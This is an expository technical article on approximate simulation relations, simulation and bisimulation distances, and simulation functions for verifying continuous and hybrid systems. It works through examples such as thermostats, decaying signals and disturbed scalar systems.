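# Approximate simulation relations and simulation functions for continuous and hybrid systems

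## Exact simulation between systems, and why it fails for measured quantities

An approximate simulation relation guarantees that one dynamical system can follow another without their observable outputs ever differing by more than a fixed amount. Antoine Girard and George Pappas (2007) set out the idea in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* for systems whose outputs are measured quantities, such as temperatures, positions and voltages. Engineers use it to replace a model that is too large to check or control directly with a smaller one, and to apply conclusions about the smaller model to the original with a known error. The idea draws on control engineers' long practice of replacing large differential equations with smaller ones and accepting an error, and on the simulation relations that computer scientists had long used to compare programs and circuits. Those relations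 require equal outputs, and this section explains why that requirement fails when the outputs are real numbers.

### Transition systems

A transition system can describe both a computer program and a cooling engine, which allows the two to be compared. It consists of a set of states, a set of labels, a set of moves (each leads from one state to another and carries a label), a set of initial states, a set of possible outputs, and a map that attaches one output to every state. Any of these sets may be infinite. An observer can see only the output of a state. Girard and Pappas assume that every state has at least one move out of it, so that no run gets stuck. A system is deterministic if it has a single initial state and no state has two moves with the same label.

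A lamp with a push button has two states, off and on, two labels, "press" and "wait", and two outputs, dark and light. It starts in the off state. A press switches the state and a wait leaves it unchanged. A trajectory is an infinite sequence of moves from an initial state. An observer who writes down the outputs and the labels between them might record dark, press, light, wait, light, press, dark, and so on. The language of the system is the set of all records it can produce, and its reachable set is the set of outputs that occur in at least one record. The lamp's reachable set contains both dark and light.

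This lamp is deterministic. If its contact is loose, a press might or might not work, so each state has two moves labelled "press" and the system is nondeterministic. Its language still contains every record of the working lamp, but also records in which the lamp stays dark after a press. Nondeterminism means only that both outcomes are possible, with no probabilities attached.

Much of the theory is motivated by safety verification, the problem of determining whether the reachable set contains any output from a given unsafe set.

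### Differential equations and thermostats

A differential equation becomes a transition system once durations serve as labels. Suppose that a quantity x decays towards zero while an unknown disturbance d pushes it about:

x' = −x + d, with d anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 at each instant.

Here x' is the rate of change of x. The states are the real numbers and the output is x itself. A move labelled t goes from p to q if some course of the disturbance over time t takes x from p to q. From p = 1 with t = 1, q can be any number between about 0.305 and 0.431. The disturbance no longer appears as a variable, only as the choice among moves. Girard and Pappas use the same construction for any differential inclusion, which gives a set of permitted rates of change instead of a single rate.

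Labels need not be durations. *Bisimilar control systems* (Pappas, 2003), a set of lecture slides, describes several choices for linear systems. If the labels are input values, an observer knows what control the system received. Numbers of steps or durations hide the input, and a single label for everything also hides the time. The less the labels reveal, the easier it is for two systems to count as equivalent.

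A hybrid system combines continuous flow with sudden jumps, and a thermostat is the standard example. Its state consists of a mode (heater off or heater on) and a room temperature T. Each mode has its own flow. With the heater off, T' = −0.1(T − 10), so the room cools towards 10 degrees; with the heater on, T' = −0.1(T − 30), so it warms towards 30. A guard is the condition that allows a jump to another mode. Suppose the heater may come on when T is at or below 19 and go off when T is at or above 21. A reset is the rule for the state after the jump. Here it leaves T unchanged, since switching the heater does not change the temperature instantly, but a thermostat that also times each heating period would set its clock back to zero. Modes usually also limit which states the system may stay in. For example, if the heater may stay off only while T is at least 18, it must come on somewhere between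 19 and 18 degrees, but the model does not specify exactly where. As a transition system, the thermostat has the pairs of mode and temperature as states, the temperature as output, and the durations plus one extra label for a jump as labels.

### Simulation as a game of answering moves

Let T1 be the system of interest and T2 a proposed substitute with the same sets of labels and outputs. Simulation can be described as a game between a challenger and a responder. The challenger picks an initial state of T1, and the responder picks an initial state of T2 with the same output. In each later round, the challenger makes a move in T1, and the responder must make a move in T2 that has the same label and ends in a state with the same output. T2 simulates T1 if the responder can keep matching moves forever, whatever the challenger does.

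The formal definition collects the positions from which the responder can always go on. A set R of state pairs (s1, s2) is a simulation relation of T1 by T2 if two things hold for every pair in it:

1. s1 and s2 have the same output;
2. for every move from s1 there is a move from s2 with the same label, and the two states reached again form a pair in R.

T2 simulates T1 if a simulation relation pairs every initial state of T1 with some initial state of T2. A bisimulation relation also meets the second condition with T1 and T2 swapped, so the challenger in the game may switch systems at every round. Two systems are bisimilar if a bisimulation relation pairs every initial state of each with an initial state of the other.

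One system can produce the same records as another without simulating it. For example, a train leaves a station, goes through a tunnel and ends at a north or a south platform. The track splits at the tunnel's exit in layout A and at its entrance in layout B. An observer who sees only "station", "tunnel", "north" and "south" gets the same records from both layouts. Layout A simulates layout B, but B does not simulate A. When the challenger's train enters the tunnel in A, the responder has to commit to a branch in B, and the challenger can then go to the other platform.

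Continuous systems can also produce the same outputs without being bisimilar, as van der Schaft showed in *Equivalence of dynamical systems by bisimulation* (2004). He compares a system in which a disturbance sets the acceleration of the output with one in which it sets the velocity. Both can produce every infinitely smooth output curve, but they are not bisimilar, because the state of the acceleration system fixes the initial slope of the output, while the velocity system can start with any slope. This result depends on the labels. Van der Schaft requires the outputs to agree at every instant throughout each move. If the labels are durations and outputs are compared only at the end of each move, the two systems are bisimilar, because an unbounded acceleration can bring the output to any value in any positive time.

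The relations form a chain, each implying the next:

If T1 and T2 are bisimilar, then T2 simulates T1. If T2 simulates T1, then the language of T1 lies within that of T2, which implies that the reachable set of T1 lies within that of T2.

Verifiers can use the inclusion of reachable sets to prove safety. If T1 can reach only outputs that T2 can reach, and T2 reaches nothing unsafe, then T1 is safe. If T2 does reach an unsafe output, T1 may still be safe, because that output may be a by-product of the simplification. Simulation alone cannot settle whether T1 reaches it, but bisimilarity can, since it makes the two reachable sets equal.

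Inclusion of the reachable sets is enough for safety, but the stronger simulation relations are easier to check. Girard and Pappas describe checking language inclusion as computationally demanding for finite systems and infeasible for most infinite ones. Checking that a given relation is a simulation requires looking only one transition ahead from each pair of states, and takes polynomial time for finite systems. For deterministic systems, simulation is equivalent to language inclusion, and bisimilarity to language equality, because the simulating system never has more than one matching transition to choose from.

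Bisimulation has been most successful where it reduces an infinite system to a finite one. Timed automata, which are finite machines with clocks, have infinitely many states because clocks take real values. But if the labels hide exact durations, each timed automaton is bisimilar to a finite system that a computer can search exhaustively. Hybrid systems in general have no such finite reduction, and no algorithm decides reachability for all of them.

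### Two signals that differ in the fourth decimal

For linear systems, an exact theory existed before the approximate one. Pappas looks for a smaller system with state z = Hx, where the matrix H keeps some information about the full state x and discards the rest. He requires that the discarded directions have no effect on the output, and that the dynamics map discarded directions to discarded directions, except for components that a hidden input could have produced. In his example, a system with four variables reduces to one with two, and a discarded variable becomes a free input.

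Van der Schaft's algorithm compares any two linear systems, whether or not one is a reduction of the other. It starts with all pairs of states that have equal outputs and removes those from which the outputs cannot stay equal. Each round either lowers the dimension of the remaining subspace or changes nothing, so the algorithm ends after finitely many rounds with the largest possible relation.

Now take the two systems x1' = −x1 and x2' = −1.001·x2, with no disturbance and with outputs x1 and x2. The pairs with equal outputs form the line x1 = x2. From a pair (a, a) on that line, the state moves in the direction (−a, −1.001a), which leaves the line unless a = 0. The algorithm therefore removes every pair except (0, 0). The two systems are not bisimilar when started from the same nonzero value, and neither simulates the other.

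If both systems start at 1, their outputs at time t are e^(−t) and e^(−1.001t). The gap between them peaks at about 0.00037 near t = 1 and then shrinks to zero. If the outputs are voltages that start at one volt, a meter with an error of one millivolt cannot tell them apart. The reachable sets are identical, since each system passes through every number from 1 down to, but not including, 0. Every safety question therefore has the same answer for both systems, but no exact simulation relation exists to transfer that answer from one to the other.

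Decay rates come from measurement, and no measurement distinguishes 1 from every number close to it. Whether two such models are exactly bisimilar therefore depends on digits that nobody has measured. An exact relation is still possible if the substitute model allows a range of rates. For example, the system x' = −r·x, where r may vary between 1 and 1.001, simulates both signals. Girard and Pappas acknowledge that exact relations can absorb errors in a similar way, through additional variables or states, but these limit the reduction in model size that the substitution was meant to achieve.

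### Distances in place of equality

The same problem had come up earlier in the study of random processes. A labelled Markov chain is a transition system whose moves have probabilities, and two of its states are bisimilar only if those probabilities match exactly. In *Metrics for Labeled Markov Systems*, Desharnais, Gupta and colleagues (1999) observed that a slight change in the probabilities destroys the equivalence. One of their motivating examples was a telephone exchange component that handles alarms from a larger system and is available only as a black box, so its probabilities can only be estimated.

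Calling two processes equivalent when their probabilities are close does not work, because P may be close to Q and Q to R while P and R are too far apart. A metric lets us track how these errors add up. It assigns to every two points a distance d of at least zero that is zero only when the points coincide, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality d(P, R) ≤ d(P, Q) + d(Q, R). A pseudometric also allows distance zero between different points, which suits processes, since different processes may be bisimilar. In the distance of Desharnais and colleagues, two processes are at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar. Two processes that make a single move with probabilities p and q are c·|p − q| apart, where c is between 0 and 1 and gives later differences less weight. If a move with probability 1 comes first, the distance is c²·|p − q|.

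Replacing an equivalence with a distance does not by itself make a comparison robust. Jaeger and colleagues observed that bisimilarity distances can jump when the transition probabilities change slightly. In response, *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) proposes a stricter bisimilarity under which the distance stays small after such changes.

In 2004, de Alfaro, Faella and Stoelinga moved from probabilities to quantities, using systems whose states carry values from a metric space instead of true-or-false propositions. The report version of their work, *Linear and Branching System Metrics* (2005), derives "linear" distances from language inclusion and "branching" distances from simulation. In their setting, the two kinds of distance can differ even for deterministic systems, although exact language inclusion and simulation coincide for such systems. Girard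 and Pappas extended the branching distance to systems with infinitely many states, as differential equations require.

One more tool, the Hausdorff distance, measures how far apart two sets are. Its directed form, from a set A to a set B, takes each point of A, finds how near B comes to it, and keeps the largest of these gaps:

h(A, B) = sup over a in A of ( inf over b in B of d(a, b) ).

If A is the interval from 0 to 1 and B is the interval from 0 to 3, then h(A, B) = 0 and h(B, A) = 2. The undirected distance is the larger of the two. For safety, only one direction matters, namely how far the reachable outputs of T1 extend outside those of T2.

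The distance between the reachable sets of the two decaying signals is 0 in both directions. This distance ignores when each output occurs, so it does not reflect the gap of 0.00037 between the signals at equal times. Approximate simulation accounts for that gap because it matches transitions step by step, as exact simulation does, but lets the outputs of paired states differ by up to a precision ε.

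## Approximate simulation relations and the distance between two systems

An approximate simulation relation has the same two conditions as an exact one, except that the outputs of paired states may differ by up to ε. Let T1 and T2 be transition systems with the same labels and the same set of outputs, and let d be a metric on those outputs. A set R of state pairs (s1, s2) is an ε-approximate simulation relation of T1 by T2 if two things hold for every pair in it:

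1. the outputs of s1 and s2 are at most ε apart;
2. for every move from s1 there is a move from s2 with the same label, and the two states reached again form a pair in R.

T2 approximately simulates T1 with precision ε if such a relation pairs every initial state of T1 with some initial state of T2. Setting ε = 0 gives exact simulation.

The following two systems run in discrete steps, and x+ stands for the value of x one step later:

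T1: x+ = 0.5x + w, with w anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 at each step.

T2: z+ = 0.5z.

Each state is its own output, all moves carry the same label, and both systems may start anywhere between −1 and 1. T2 is T1 without the disturbance w. Let R contain all pairs with |x − z| ≤ 0.2, so the first condition holds with ε = 0.2. The difference e = x − z evolves as e+ = 0.5e + w. If e is at most 0.2 in size, the next difference is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the new pair is also in R and the second condition holds. Since R pairs every starting value of x with the equal value of z, T2 approximately simulates T1 with precision 0.2.

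Replacing 0.2 with 0.15 breaks the argument, because a difference of 0.15 can grow to 0.075 + 0.1 = 0.175 in one step. A relation must therefore leave out pairs whose outputs are close now but which T1 can drive apart. This matters even more when the outputs show only part of the state. Two cars side by side have the same position, but if one is much faster they will soon be far apart, so a relation that compares positions must also limit the difference in speed.

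In an ε-approximate bisimulation relation, T1 must also match the moves of T2 in the same way. Two systems are approximately bisimilar with precision ε if such a relation pairs every initial state of each system with an initial state of the other.

### Why the gap does not accumulate

Although the second condition concerns only single moves, the two conditions together bound the distance between outputs at every step of a trajectory. *Approximate Simulation Relations for Hybrid Systems* (Girard, Julius and Pappas, 2007) proves this by induction. Let p0, p1, p2, … be the states along any trajectory of T1. Since p0 is an initial state, R pairs it with some initial state q0 of T2. If T2 has reached a state qn paired with pn, then by the second condition it can match the move from pn to pn+1 with a move that has the same label and ends in a state qn+1 paired with pn+1. Repeating this gives a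 whole trajectory of T2 with the same labels. All the pairs (pn, qn) lie in R, so by the first condition the outputs are at most ε apart at every step. If the labels are durations, this means at the end of every move.

The bound on the gap at step n + 1 comes from membership in R, not from adding a new error to the gap at step n. In the example, the gap never exceeds 0.2 from equal starting values, because each step halves the old difference and the disturbance adds at most 0.1. Summing the disturbances without the halving would give a bound of 10 after a hundred steps.

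The theorem is useful only if an approximate simulation relation exists, and often none does. If T1 is x+ = x + w and T2 is z+ = z, a constant disturbance of 0.1 widens the gap between x and z by 0.1 at every step, so no relation exists for any finite ε. If T1 is x+ = 2x + w, the gap grows exponentially.

Every output T1 can reach therefore lies within ε of an output T2 can reach. If all reachable outputs of T2 are more than ε away from the unsafe set, T1 is safe.

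### Tolerances add along a chain of models

Exact simulation is transitive, meaning that if T2 simulates T1 and T3 simulates T2, then T3 simulates T1. Approximate simulation with a fixed precision ε > 0 is not transitive in general. For example, suppose three systems have constant outputs 0, 0.8 and 1.6. With ε = 1, the second approximately simulates the first and the third approximately simulates the second, but the third does not approximately simulate the first because their outputs are 1.6 apart.

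Precisions add when approximate simulations are chained. Suppose T2 approximately simulates T1 with precision ε1, and T3 approximately simulates T2 with precision ε2. Pair a state s1 of T1 with a state s3 of T3 whenever some state s2 of T2 is paired with both. The outputs of s1 and s3 are then at most ε1 + ε2 apart, by the triangle inequality. T2 can match any transition of T1 from s1 with a transition from s2, and T3 can match that transition with one from s3. The new states of T1 and T3 are paired because both are paired with the new state of T2. So T3 approximately simulates T1 with precision ε1 + ε2.

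This lets an engineer simplify a model in stages. If a ten-variable model follows a hundred-variable one to within 0.05, and a finite model follows the ten-variable one to within 0.1, the finite model follows the original to within 0.15. The sum is only an upper bound. If three systems had constant outputs of 0, 0.8 and 0, the tolerances would add up to 1.6, although the first and last outputs are identical.

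The rule also holds for systems other than those of Girard and Pappas. *Computing Distinguishing Formulae for Threshold-Based Behavioural Distances* (2026) proves it in an abstract setting that includes labelled Markov chains. In *Approximate equivalence and synchronization of metric transition systems* (2008), Julius, D'Innocenzo and colleagues also let the labels of matched moves differ slightly, which can represent a tolerance in time. They find that the tolerances on labels and on outputs both add.

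Girard and Pappas point out that the relation becomes transitive again if T2 only has to approximately simulate T1 for some ε. But this relation is very weak. If the outputs lie in a bounded range and every label is available in every state, any two systems approximately simulate each other once ε is as large as the range, so a claim that one system approximately simulates another means little without the value of ε.

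### The tightest precision as a distance

A relation with precision 0.2 also has precision 0.3, so the smallest precision is the most informative. Girard and Pappas define the simulation metric, or simulation distance, from T1 to T2 as the infimum of all ε with which T2 approximately simulates T1, or infinity if no such ε exists. It satisfies the triangle inequality because precisions add when relations are composed. It is a directed distance, since the distance from T1 to T2 can differ from the distance from T2 to T1. The bisimulation distance is the infimum of all ε with which the two systems are approximately bisimilar, and it is symmetric.

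They define two more distances without any relation between states. The reachability distance is the directed Hausdorff distance from the reachable set of T1 to that of T2. The language distance compares whole trajectories. The distance between two trajectories with the same labels is the largest gap between their outputs at any step, and it is infinite if the labels differ. The language distance is then the directed Hausdorff distance from the language of T1 to that of T2. The four distances have a fixed order:

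reachability ≤ language ≤ simulation ≤ bisimulation.

If a trajectory of T2 is close to a trajectory of T1, it passes near every output on the T1 trajectory, which gives the first inequality. The induction proof gives the second. The third holds because every approximate bisimulation relation is also an approximate simulation relation.

For the pair x+ = 0.5x + w and z+ = 0.5z, the reachability distance is 0 because both systems reach exactly the outputs from −1 to 1. The other three distances are all 0.2. A constant disturbance of w = 0.1 drives x towards 0.2, while z always tends to 0.

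### Close languages, distant simulation

Girard (2013), in *Symbolic Control of Incrementally Stable Systems*, gives an example in which the language distance is 0 and the bisimulation distance is 2. The systems have the shape of the two train layouts, with numbers as outputs. System A starts at 0, goes to 1, and then goes to 2 or 4. System B starts at 0 and goes to one of two states with output 1, one leading only to 2 and the other only to 4. In both systems, the last output then repeats forever.

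Both systems produce the sequences 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 4, so their languages are equal. But as with the trains, the responder has to commit to a branch of B too early, and the challenger can then force a gap of 2. Replacing 4 with 100 in both systems leaves the language distance at 0 and raises the simulation distance to 98, so a small language distance does not limit the simulation distance. *Distances for Weighted Transition Systems* (2011) proves more generally that, for all but trivial ways of comparing trajectories, some systems have states that are arbitrarily close by the language-based distance but not close by the simulation-based one.

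Girard's third system, C, has the single trajectory 0, 1, 3. C approximately simulates A with precision 1, since 3 is one away from both 2 and 4. B approximately simulates C, also with precision 1. In this example, the simulation distance from A to B is 2, exactly the sum of the two precisions.

The bisimulation distance between two systems can be larger than both of the simulation distances between them. Suppose we add to A a second state with output 1 that leads only to 2. The enlarged system and A simulate each other exactly. In the bisimulation game, however, the challenger can move to the new state in the enlarged system. After the responder moves to the middle state of A, the challenger can switch systems and go to 4 in A, and the responder can only answer with 2.

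The simulation distance is still the more practical of the two because it is easier to compute. Girard explains that choosing a trajectory of T2 to approximate one of T1 may require knowing the whole trajectory of T1 in advance, while the responder in the simulation game needs to know only the current move.

If T2 is deterministic, the simulation and language distances are equal, just as the exact relations coincide. *Linear and Branching System Metrics* shows that the two distances can differ even for deterministic systems, but it probably uses "deterministic" in a different sense. If moves have no labels, a system can count as deterministic when the successors of each state all have different outputs, because an exact output then identifies the move, though an approximate one does not. For example, suppose one system goes from 0 to 1 and then 2, or from 0 to 1.1 and then 4, and another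 goes from 0 to 1.05 and then to either 2 or 4. Every trajectory of the second lies within 0.05 of a trajectory of the first. But when the first system has to answer the move to 1.05, it must choose between 1 and 1.1 before the next move is known, and the final gap can be 2.

Girard and Pappas also prove that the language, simulation and bisimulation distances are compositional, so engineers who replace each component of a larger system with an approximation can bound the error of the whole from the errors of the parts. Julius and colleagues show that the sum of the components' tolerances is such a bound when the gap between combined outputs is the sum of the separate gaps. The reachability distance is not compositional. Suppose two lamps blink in step, so that they are always both dark or both lit. A lamp that blinks with the opposite timing reaches the same two outputs, so its reachability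 distance from either lamp is 0. But if it replaces one of them, one lamp is dark while the other is lit, which never happens with the original pair.

### When distance zero means exact simulation

If T2 simulates T1 exactly, the simulation distance is 0. The converse can fail because the distance is an infimum, and there may be no relation that attains it. Suppose T1 always has output 0 and T2 has initial states with the constant outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on. For every ε > 0, T2 has an initial state whose output is less than ε, so the distance is 0. But no state of T2 has output 0, so T2 does not simulate T1 exactly.

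The same thing can happen with a disturbance. Suppose both systems follow x+ = 0.5x + w, with w in [−0.1, 0.1] for T1 and in (−0.1, 0.1) for T2. T2 can follow T1 arbitrarily closely, but it cannot exactly match the move from 1 to 0.6, which requires w = 0.1.

Girard and Pappas rule out such cases with regularity conditions. The set of initial states must be compact, which means closed and bounded when the state consists of finitely many real variables. The output must depend continuously on the state. For each label, the set of possible next states must be compact and vary continuously with the current state, and a label available in one state must also be available in all nearby states. A further condition matters only for infinite-dimensional states, such as those of partial differential equations.

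For regular systems, distance 0 means exact simulation. The proof uses the largest ε-approximate simulation relation for each ε, which exists because any union of such relations is again one. As ε shrinks to 0, these largest relations shrink too, and the pairs that belong to all of them have equal outputs. For each such pair and each move of T1, T2 has a matching move at every ε > 0, although this move may change with ε. Compactness ensures that the matching moves have a limit among T2's available moves, and this limit works for every ε at once. The pairs that belong to all the largest relations therefore form an exact simulation relation.

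Every finite system is regular. A system derived from a differential inclusion is also regular if the initial set is compact, the output is continuous, and the permitted rates of change form compact convex sets that are Lipschitz continuous in the state. For systems with discrete moves, compactness is replaced by finite branching, which means that each state has only finitely many moves. *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* (2022) shows that under this condition, a simulation distance of at most ε is equivalent to the existence of a suitable family of relations.

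### Counting errors instead of bounding a gap

A bound on the output gap is not very informative for systems whose outputs are symbols. Two symbols are either equal or different, so the largest gap between two sequences is the same whether they differ once or at every step. In *Simulation Distances*, Černý, Henzinger and Radhakrishna therefore measure how often the responder fails to match the other system's symbol.

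In this game, the responder may cheat by making an existing move with the wrong symbol, and it receives a penalty each time. The distance is the long-run average penalty when the challenger tries to maximize it and the responder tries to minimize it. In one example, the specification allows at most two b's in a row. If an implementation outputs b forever, the responder must cheat at every third move, so the distance is 1/3. If another implementation repeats three b's followed by an a, the distance is 1/4. The second implementation has the smaller distance because it breaks the rule less often, whereas a bound on the largest gap would be the same for both.

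Černý and colleagues call this the correctness distance. Their coverage distance lets the implementation cheat instead, and measures how much of the permitted behaviour the implementation leaves out. Their robustness distance measures how many unexpected errors the implementation can make while the specification still accepts the result. *Measuring Masking Fault-Tolerance* (2018) later pointed out that the robustness distance applies only to implementations that are already correct, and that it need not be 0 between a system and itself.

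Long-run averages suit error rates but not physical safety. If a reactor overheats by 50 degrees for one minute and then follows its model perfectly forever, the average gap is 0. Fahrenberg and Legay (2013), in *Generalized Quantitative Analysis of Metric Transition Systems*, point out that the right way to compare trajectories depends on the application. Their framework covers the largest gap, the long-run average and sums that give later gaps less weight. They show that, of these, only the average can be 0 for two different infinite trajectories, as it is when they agree from some step on.

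Černý and colleagues can compute their distances between finite systems in polynomial time for safety specifications. Girard and Pappas's systems may have infinitely many states, and finding the smallest ε takes a different calculation.

### Computing the distance move by move

The branching distance assigns a number to every pair of states: the worst output gap that can ever occur from there on, if T2 answers each move as well as it can. Girard and Pappas obtain it by looking further and further ahead. The starting value B0(s1, s2) is the present gap between the outputs. Each further round takes one more move into account:

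Bn+1(s1, s2) = max { d(output of s1, output of s2), sup over moves s1 → s1′ of ( inf over moves s2 → s2′ with the same label of Bn(s1′, s2′) ) }.

Each move of T1 is matched with the move of T2 that makes the future gap smallest. The new value is the larger of the present gap and the largest of these future gaps. The values never decrease from one round to the next, and their limit is the branching distance B.

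For x+ = 0.5x + w and z+ = 0.5z, T2 has only one possible answer, so the infimum disappears. From a difference of size |e|, the largest possible next difference is 0.5|e| + 0.1. If the states start out equal, the rounds give

0, 0.1, 0.15, 0.175, 0.1875, …

Each number is half the previous one plus 0.1. After n rounds the value is 0.2 × (1 − 1/2^n), which tends to 0.2. If the states start more than 0.2 apart, the gap can only shrink, so the largest gap is the initial one. Together, the two cases give B(x, z) = max(|x − z|, 0.2).

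The simulation distance from T1 to T2 is the worst case over the initial states x of T1, with the best initial state z of T2 chosen for each x. In this example, T2 can always start at z = x, so the distance is 0.2.

For regular systems, the pairs with B ≤ ε form the largest ε-approximate simulation relation. An equivalent calculation therefore starts with all pairs whose outputs are within ε and repeatedly removes those from which T1 has a transition that T2 cannot match. With ε = 0.19, the first round keeps only the pairs with 0.5|e| + 0.1 ≤ 0.19, or |e| ≤ 0.18. The next three rounds lower the limit to 0.16, 0.12 and 0.04, and the fifth removes every remaining pair, so T2 does not approximately simulate T1 with precision 0.19. With ε = 0.2, the first round removes nothing, so the calculation ends.

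In the other direction, T1 must match each move of T2, and the disturbance w can be chosen to do this. If x = z, setting w = 0 gives x+ = z+, so T1 simulates T2 exactly and the distance is 0. The bisimulation distance is 0.2, because a challenger who may move in either system does best by always moving in T1.

The branching distance also satisfies the equation obtained by replacing both Bn and Bn+1 with B in the formula above. This equation usually has many solutions. In the example, max(|x − z|, c) is a solution for every c ≥ 0.2. Girard and Pappas show that the branching distance is the smallest solution, and the iteration converges to it because it approaches from below.

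The iteration stops after finitely many rounds for finite systems but may never stop for infinite ones. In the example, the values approach 0.2 without reaching it. Stopping early is unsafe because the result can be too small. After three rounds the calculation gives 0.175, which is less than the gap that can actually occur. A safety argument needs an upper bound on the gap, and a function that satisfies the equation with "at least" in place of "equals" provides one, since it is never smaller than the branching distance.

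## Simulation functions as proofs that outputs stay close

A simulation function assigns to every pair of states a number that the output gap will never exceed from there on, provided T2 answers well. It is a function V of pairs (s1, s2), with values from 0 to infinity, that satisfies the following inequality for every pair:

V(s1, s2) ≥ max { d(output of s1, output of s2), sup over moves s1 → s1′ of ( inf over moves s2 → s2′ with the same label of V(s1′, s2′) ) }.

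So V is at least the current output gap, and T2 can match every transition of T1 without increasing V. Girard and Pappas also impose the technical condition that, for every ε, the set of pairs with V ≤ ε is closed, meaning it contains its limit points. Where V is infinite, it gives no bound on the gap.

The scalar pair from the previous section is x+ = 0.5x + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1, and z+ = 0.5z. Its branching distance, V = max(|x − z|, 0.2), is a simulation function. V is at least the output gap, and it never increases, because a difference of at most 0.2 stays at most 0.2 and a larger one shrinks.

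The function |x − z| alone is not a simulation function, because it is 0 for equal states and can rise to 0.1 one step later. The floor of 0.2 bounds the gap that the disturbance keeps creating, and |x − z| bounds any larger gap between the initial states. Girard and Pappas use functions of this form for linear systems in general in *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems*. One part bounds the error while the effect of the initial states dies away, and a constant bounds the error that remains.

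### From the function to a precision

For any ε, the set R of pairs with V(s1, s2) ≤ ε is an ε-approximate simulation relation. The output gap of a pair in R is at most V, which is at most ε. Now suppose T1 moves from s1 to s1′. By the inequality, the infimum of V(s1′, s2′) over T2's matching moves from s2 to s2′ is at most V(s1, s2) ≤ ε. If some matching move attains that infimum, the resulting pair (s1′, s2′) is in R.

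This last step needs the closed sets. If T2's possible next states also form a compact set, a best answer exists among them, and the pairs with V = 0 always form an exact simulation relation. Without compactness the step can fail. In the earlier example, where T2's disturbance range lacks its endpoints, |x − z| satisfies the inequality, but the pairs with |x − z| = 0 do not form an exact simulation relation.

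The initial states then determine the precision:

ε = sup over initial s1 of ( inf over initial s2 of V(s1, s2) ).

In the scalar example, suppose x can start anywhere between −1 and 1. The same function V can be used to find ε for different sets of starting points for z. If z can also start anywhere between −1 and 1, ε is 0.2, as before. If z can start only at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, the nearest starting point may be up to 0.25 away from x, and ε is 0.25. If z must start at 0, ε is 1.

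Any simulation function V gives a valid precision, but not always the tightest one. The branching distance B is at most V everywhere. For regular systems, B also satisfies the inequality with equality, so it is itself a simulation function and therefore the smallest one. The bound on B follows by induction on the rounds that construct it. The starting value B0 is the present output gap, which is at most V. If Bn is at most V everywhere, replacing V with Bn on the right of the inequality cannot increase that side. The right side then equals Bn+1, so Bn+1 is also at most V, and the bound carries over to the limit B.

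The rounds approach B from below and each simulation function bounds it from above, so together they enclose a distance that nobody can compute exactly. In the scalar example, three rounds give a lower bound of 0.175 on the simulation distance, and the simulation function max(|x − z|, 0.3) gives an upper bound of 0.3.

### Continuous time

With differential equations, T1 can move for any duration and under any course of its disturbance, so the inequality for moves is hard to check directly. Girard and colleagues use a condition on rates of change instead. Let the two systems be x1' = f1(x1, u1) and x2' = f2(x2, u2), where the disturbances u1 and u2 take values in sets U1 and U2. A differentiable function V is a simulation function if it is at least the output gap and, at every pair of states,

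sup over u1 in U1 of ( inf over u2 in U2 of ( ∂V/∂x1 · f1(x1, u1) + ∂V/∂x2 · f2(x2, u2) ) ) ≤ 0.

The sum in the inner brackets is the rate at which V changes as both systems run. If the condition holds, then for every signal u1 there is a signal u2 that keeps V from rising above its initial value. The output gap therefore never exceeds that value.

The two decaying signals of the first section, x1' = −x1 and x2' = −1.001·x2, have no exact simulation relation, but they do have a simulation function:

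V = |x1 − x2| + 0.001·|x2|.

The gap |x1 − x2| grows at a rate of at most 0.001·|x2| − |x1 − x2|. The second term of V shrinks at a rate of 0.001001·|x2|, which is slightly more than the first term can gain, so V never increases. V has no derivative at its corners, x1 = x2 and x2 = 0, but it does not increase there either. If both signals start at one volt, V starts at 0.001, and the outputs stay within one millivolt of each other at all times. The actual gap peaks at about 0.00037 volts, so the bound is between two and three times the actual peak. The second term of V is necessary because two equal signals drift apart by an amount that depends on how large they are.

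There are no disturbances here, so the sup and inf disappear, and the condition only requires that V not increase along the joint trajectory. Control engineers know such functions from stability theory, where a Lyapunov function is a quantity, like the energy of a pendulum with friction, that never increases along a system's trajectories and so proves that the system stays near its rest position. A simulation function proves in the same way that the gap between two systems' outputs stays small.

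### T2 answers after T1 has moved

With disturbances, the order of sup and inf matters. The sup over T1's moves comes first, so T2 chooses its answer knowing T1's move. Suppose both systems now have a disturbance:

T1: x+ = 0.5x + w, and T2: z+ = 0.5z + v, with w and v both between −0.1 and 0.1.

If T2 chooses v after w, it can set v = w. The difference then halves at every step, so |x − z| is a simulation function and T2 simulates T1 exactly. If T2 had to choose v first, T1 could always choose w at least 0.1 away from v, so two equal states could be 0.1 apart after one step. T2 could then guarantee a precision of 0.1 at best.

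A robust control Lyapunov function, which engineers use to stabilise a system against disturbances, must meet a stronger condition than a simulation function, because one control must make the Lyapunov function decrease for every disturbance that might follow. Girard and colleagues make this comparison by treating u1 as the disturbance and u2 as the control.

The weaker order of choice is valid for verification because the safety argument requires only that a nearby trajectory of T2 exist for every trajectory of T1. But if T2 is a physical machine that has to follow T1 as it runs, it must be able to measure T1's current input or disturbance before it responds.

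### Small errors at every step

Many models come with a one-step error, which is the largest gap that can open in one step if both systems start it in the same state. In the scalar example it is 0.1, and the gap never exceeds 0.2 from equal starting values. Now replace 0.5 by 1.1 in both systems:

T1: x+ = 1.1x + w, and T2: z+ = 1.1z.

The one-step error is still 0.1, but the difference now evolves as e+ = 1.1e + w. Starting from 0, a constant disturbance of 0.1 makes it grow to 1.1^k − 1 after k steps, which is about 1.6 after 10 steps and 116 after 50. The table below gives the largest possible gap between two systems that start at the same value and both multiply their state by a factor a.

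| Factor a | One-step error | Gap after 10 steps | Gap after 50 steps | Bound for all time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | none |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 116 | none |

An engineer who reset T2 to T1's state before every step would measure the same error in all four rows, because resetting removes the old error. What happens to an old error without the reset depends on a. If a is below 1, each step shrinks it, and the gap never exceeds the one-step error divided by 1 − a. This bound can still be large. With a = 0.99, a one-step error of 0.1 can build up to a gap of 10.

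For a = 1.1, the only simulation function is infinite everywhere, which gives no useful bound. From any pair of states, T1 has a disturbance that pushes the two states further apart, and the gap then grows without limit. The branching distance is therefore infinite everywhere, and every simulation function is at least as large. T2 may still be a good model for a few steps, but no finite tolerance holds for all time.

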